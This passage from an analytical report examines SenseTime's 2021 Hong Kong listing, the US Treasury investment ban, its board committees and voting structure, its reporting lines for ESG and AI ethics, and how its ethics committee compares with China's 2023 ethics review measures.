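On 10 December, three days after the prospectus, the US Treasury put SenseTime Group Limited, a subsidiary, on its list of "Chinese military-industrial complex companies". The Treasury alleged that another SenseTime company had developed facial recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on identifying Uyghurs. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded and said it had been caught up in geopolitical tension.

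This decision restricted investment, unlike the 2019 Entity List decision, which had restricted exports to SenseTime. From 8 February 2022, Americans could not buy or sell publicly traded securities of the company on the list. Those who already held them had a year from the decision to sell.

SenseTime postponed its share sale and explained its position in a *Supplemental Prospectus* on 20 December. Its US lawyers, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, thought the ban covered only the company the Treasury had named. That company had no publicly traded securities, and investors would be buying shares in its parent. On this reading, Americans could still buy the shares and existing American shareholders could keep theirs. SenseTime excluded US investors from the offering anyway, because US regulations were still changing. It also let some investors out of their advance commitments and signed agreements with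 new ones. The final group promised about US$512 million, enough for roughly two-thirds of the shares on offer.

The ban may have weakened pressure on SenseTime from American investors. Fidelity had questioned the company about Xinjiang before the listing, and the offering brought in no new American investors who might do the same. Investors from other countries and Americans who kept their shares could still ask.

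### What the listing added

SenseTime's shares began trading on 30 December 2021. By then, the board had eight members, including three independent non-executive directors who had joined it. Four board committees started work with the listing, and SenseTime's 2025 annual report lists their current chairs.

| Board committee | Main duties at the listing | Chair at the listing | Chair in the 2025 annual report |
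|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Financial reporting, internal control and the audit | Lyn Frank Yee Chon | Lyn Frank Yee Chon |
| Remuneration | Pay of directors and senior managers | Li Wei | Lyn Frank Yee Chon |
| Nomination | Choice of directors and assessment of their independence | Li Wei | Xue Lan |
| Corporate Governance | Fair treatment of all shareholders and compliance with the listing rules | Xue Lan | Xue Lan |

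SenseTime publishes the members and duties of its board committees, and the Corporate Governance Committee must report on its work at least every six months. SenseTime has not disclosed a comparable obligation for the ethics committee. But the board committees exist mainly to protect shareholders. The Corporate Governance Committee started with 13 duties, including legal compliance and the staff code of conduct, none of which mentioned AI ethics.

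Ordinary shareholders have limited power because the founders' shares carry more votes than the Class B shares sold to the public, an arrangement known as weighted voting rights. In the supplemental prospectus, SenseTime warned that the founders could strongly influence shareholder decisions however everyone else voted. Their control may have weakened since then, because under the exchange's rules a founder's extra votes end when he stops being a director. All four executives on the board in SenseTime's *Annual Report 2021* were founders or co-founders, but Tang Xiao'ou died in 2023 and Xu Bing has also left the board.

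Executives have gained a majority on the board since the listing, going from four of eight seats to five of nine in the 2025 annual report. The three independent directors make up a third of the board, the minimum the exchange requires and the same share SenseTime once promised outsiders on the ethics committee. Xu Li is both chairman and chief executive. The Hong Kong code recommended separating the two roles, but SenseTime argued in the prospectus that combining them gave it consistent leadership and quicker decisions. If the ethics committee took a dispute with management to the board, Xu would chair the meeting and the executives could outvote the other directors.

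The most useful change for outsiders may be the yearly reporting. Before the listing, SenseTime could choose when to publish papers on ethics. Its first annual report contained an environmental, social and governance (ESG) report, and its *2024 Sustainability Report* has a chapter on AI ethics. The directors also take responsibility for what these reports contain. In the report for 2023, for example, they all undertake that it contains no false records, misleading statements or material omissions. They gave a similar undertaking for the 2025 report, which still contained the mislabelled chart.

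### The separate line for sustainability

SenseTime has a different reporting line for sustainability, with a much clearer link to the board. The board has authorised the Corporate Governance Committee to oversee ESG matters. Below it, a Sustainability Committee headed by a senior executive sets the strategy and decides major issues. A joint task force coordinates the work, and the departments carry it out. According to the 2025 report, the Sustainability Committee writes to the board at least twice a year. SenseTime also says the Corporate Governance Committee reports to the board on climate at least once a year.

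Neither the 2025 report nor the handbook includes the ethics committee in this chain, but AI ethics does reach the directors in other ways. Stronger governance of AI ethics is part of the ESG strategy, and "technology ethics" is one of 23 issues that SenseTime ranked by importance in 2025, using 66 survey responses. The board reviewed that ranking. It also reviews the sustainability report every year, so the directors should read about the committee's work there, even if the committee never reports to them directly.

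It is harder to tell how much attention the directors pay to AI ethics. SenseTime gave them ESG training in 2025, but the topics it mentions are management systems and climate risk, not AI ethics. Its table of what different groups care about lists technology ethics only under users. The topics listed under governments and regulators are greenhouse gases, waste, energy, water and climate change. This selection is odd, since the company has just taken part in a government certification of its ethics committee.

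SenseTime could join the two lines quite easily by having the ethics committee report to the Corporate Governance Committee twice a year and publishing a summary. It may already do something like this internally.

### Xue Lan and the executives

Xue Lan would be the natural person to receive such a report, because he has chaired the Corporate Governance Committee since the listing and knows the subject well. According to his biography in *Directors and Senior Management*, he was a Tsinghua professor and had also been an independent director of Neusoft, another listed company, since 2020. Since March 2019 he had chaired the national expert committee on AI governance, whose principles SenseTime cited in 2020 when it explained why it had formed its own committee.

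The biographies do not fully describe Xue's links with SenseTime. Yang Fan's entry lists a post, held since April 2021, on the strategic committee of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue heads that institute, but his own entry omits this, so only readers who already knew it would see the connection. The tie need not conflict with his independence as a director, because the exchange's tests deal mainly with shareholdings, business interests and family or professional connections. SenseTime's standard for external members of the ethics committee is broader.

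SenseTime has not confirmed that Xue sits on the ethics committee. If he does, the board has a direct source of information about the committee, but he also takes part in some of the ESG work he oversees for the board. If he does not, he can more easily question the committee, provided he receives its reports.

Xue now also chairs the Nomination Committee, whose original duties included assessing the independence of the independent directors. Four other directors, two of them independent, sit on the committee and can assess Xue's independence without him.

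The overlap among the executives is just as uncertain. Zhang Wang, the ethics committee's chair, is not a director and was not among the six senior managers listed in the prospectus. Yang Fan, who became an executive director in June 2025, was appointed in July 2021 to advise a Shanghai pilot zone on AI governance, according to the handbook.

Yang was also on the steering panel for the 2022 ethics report. So was Lin Jiemin, one of SenseTime's two joint company secretaries and a former deputy chief operating officer of Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing, which runs the stock exchange. The panel brought the ethics staff into contact with people who work closely with the board, but serving on it is not evidence that someone belonged to the ethics committee.

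### Causes of the later changes

The listing explains only some of the changes. SenseTime introduced product reviews and its ethics indicators in 2021, before it listed. It may have had investors in mind because it was preparing to list, but the exchange's rules for listed companies did not yet apply to it. Those rules better explain the yearly reports, although the exchange asks only about general subjects such as emissions, employment and product responsibility, and SenseTime decides how much to write about AI ethics.

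Generative AI had a more visible effect on the work than the listing did. In 2023 SenseTime launched SenseTrust, a set of tools for managing risks in the data, training and use of AI models. The company also has safety rules for large models, with templates for reviewers and limits on data and content, and in 2025 it trained staff in the risks of generative AI. In the handbook, SenseTime explains that the older methods are no longer enough because models now handle open-ended tasks and several kinds of media, which makes misuse harder to foresee. Tests have also not kept up with problems such as false information and attempts to trick a model. SenseTime would have faced these problems even if it had stayed private.

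### China's rules on ethics review

Chinese policy was also becoming more demanding. In March 2022 the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology. They called for ethics to come first, and for governance that follows the law, adapts quickly, suits Chinese conditions and is open to cooperation. SenseTime opened its report that year with these opinions. It also introduced its five risk levels that year, but it attributes them to a study of Chinese and foreign classification systems, conditions in China and its own experience. The opinions may have encouraged SenseTime to introduce the levels without determining their form.

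More detailed rules followed in 2023, when ten Chinese government and scientific bodies issued trial measures for science and technology ethics review. The measures took effect on 1 December 2023. An organisation that works on AI must now have an ethics review committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The main requirements are:

- at least seven members, including both men and women;
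- experts in the technology and in fields such as ethics and law;
- members from outside the organisation;
- renewable terms of no more than five years;
- at least five members at a review meeting, with the different kinds of member represented;
- approval by at least two-thirds of those present.

The six-member committee that SenseTime described in 2022 would have been one member short of the measures' minimum of seven, but it would have met the requirements for outside members and a mix of expertise. It broke no rule, because the measures came later, and SenseTime may have added members since.

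Under the attendance rule, the executives could not hold a formal review meeting alone. The voting rule gives the outsiders less power, since on a committee of seven with two outsiders, five executives who agreed would still have more than two-thirds of the votes.

A larger difference is that committee members examine and decide on projects under the measures, while the ethics team does this in SenseTime's published procedure for products. The company may send sensitive research to the committee and leave ordinary products to the team, or committee members may have a role that it has not described. The industry ministry also published draft ethics rules specifically for AI in August 2025, so the 2023 measures alone are not enough for checking SenseTime's compliance.

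The certification pilot probably tested some of these points. Its Chinese name uses the same term for an ethics review committee as the 2023 measures, so the assessors may well have used the measures as a standard. SenseTime was among the first AI companies invited to take part. It reports in the handbook that it passed, but in the 2025 sustainability report it says only that it participated and contributed experience for a future national scheme. Because this was a pilot, the authorities were testing the certification as well as the company.

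SenseTime has not published the criteria, the assessors' findings or the size of the committee they examined. Zhang's work on national AI governance standards also gives the company some influence over rules that may later apply to it. Such influence is common, because the people who write standards need advice from those who build the technology, but it makes it more important to see the assessors' findings.
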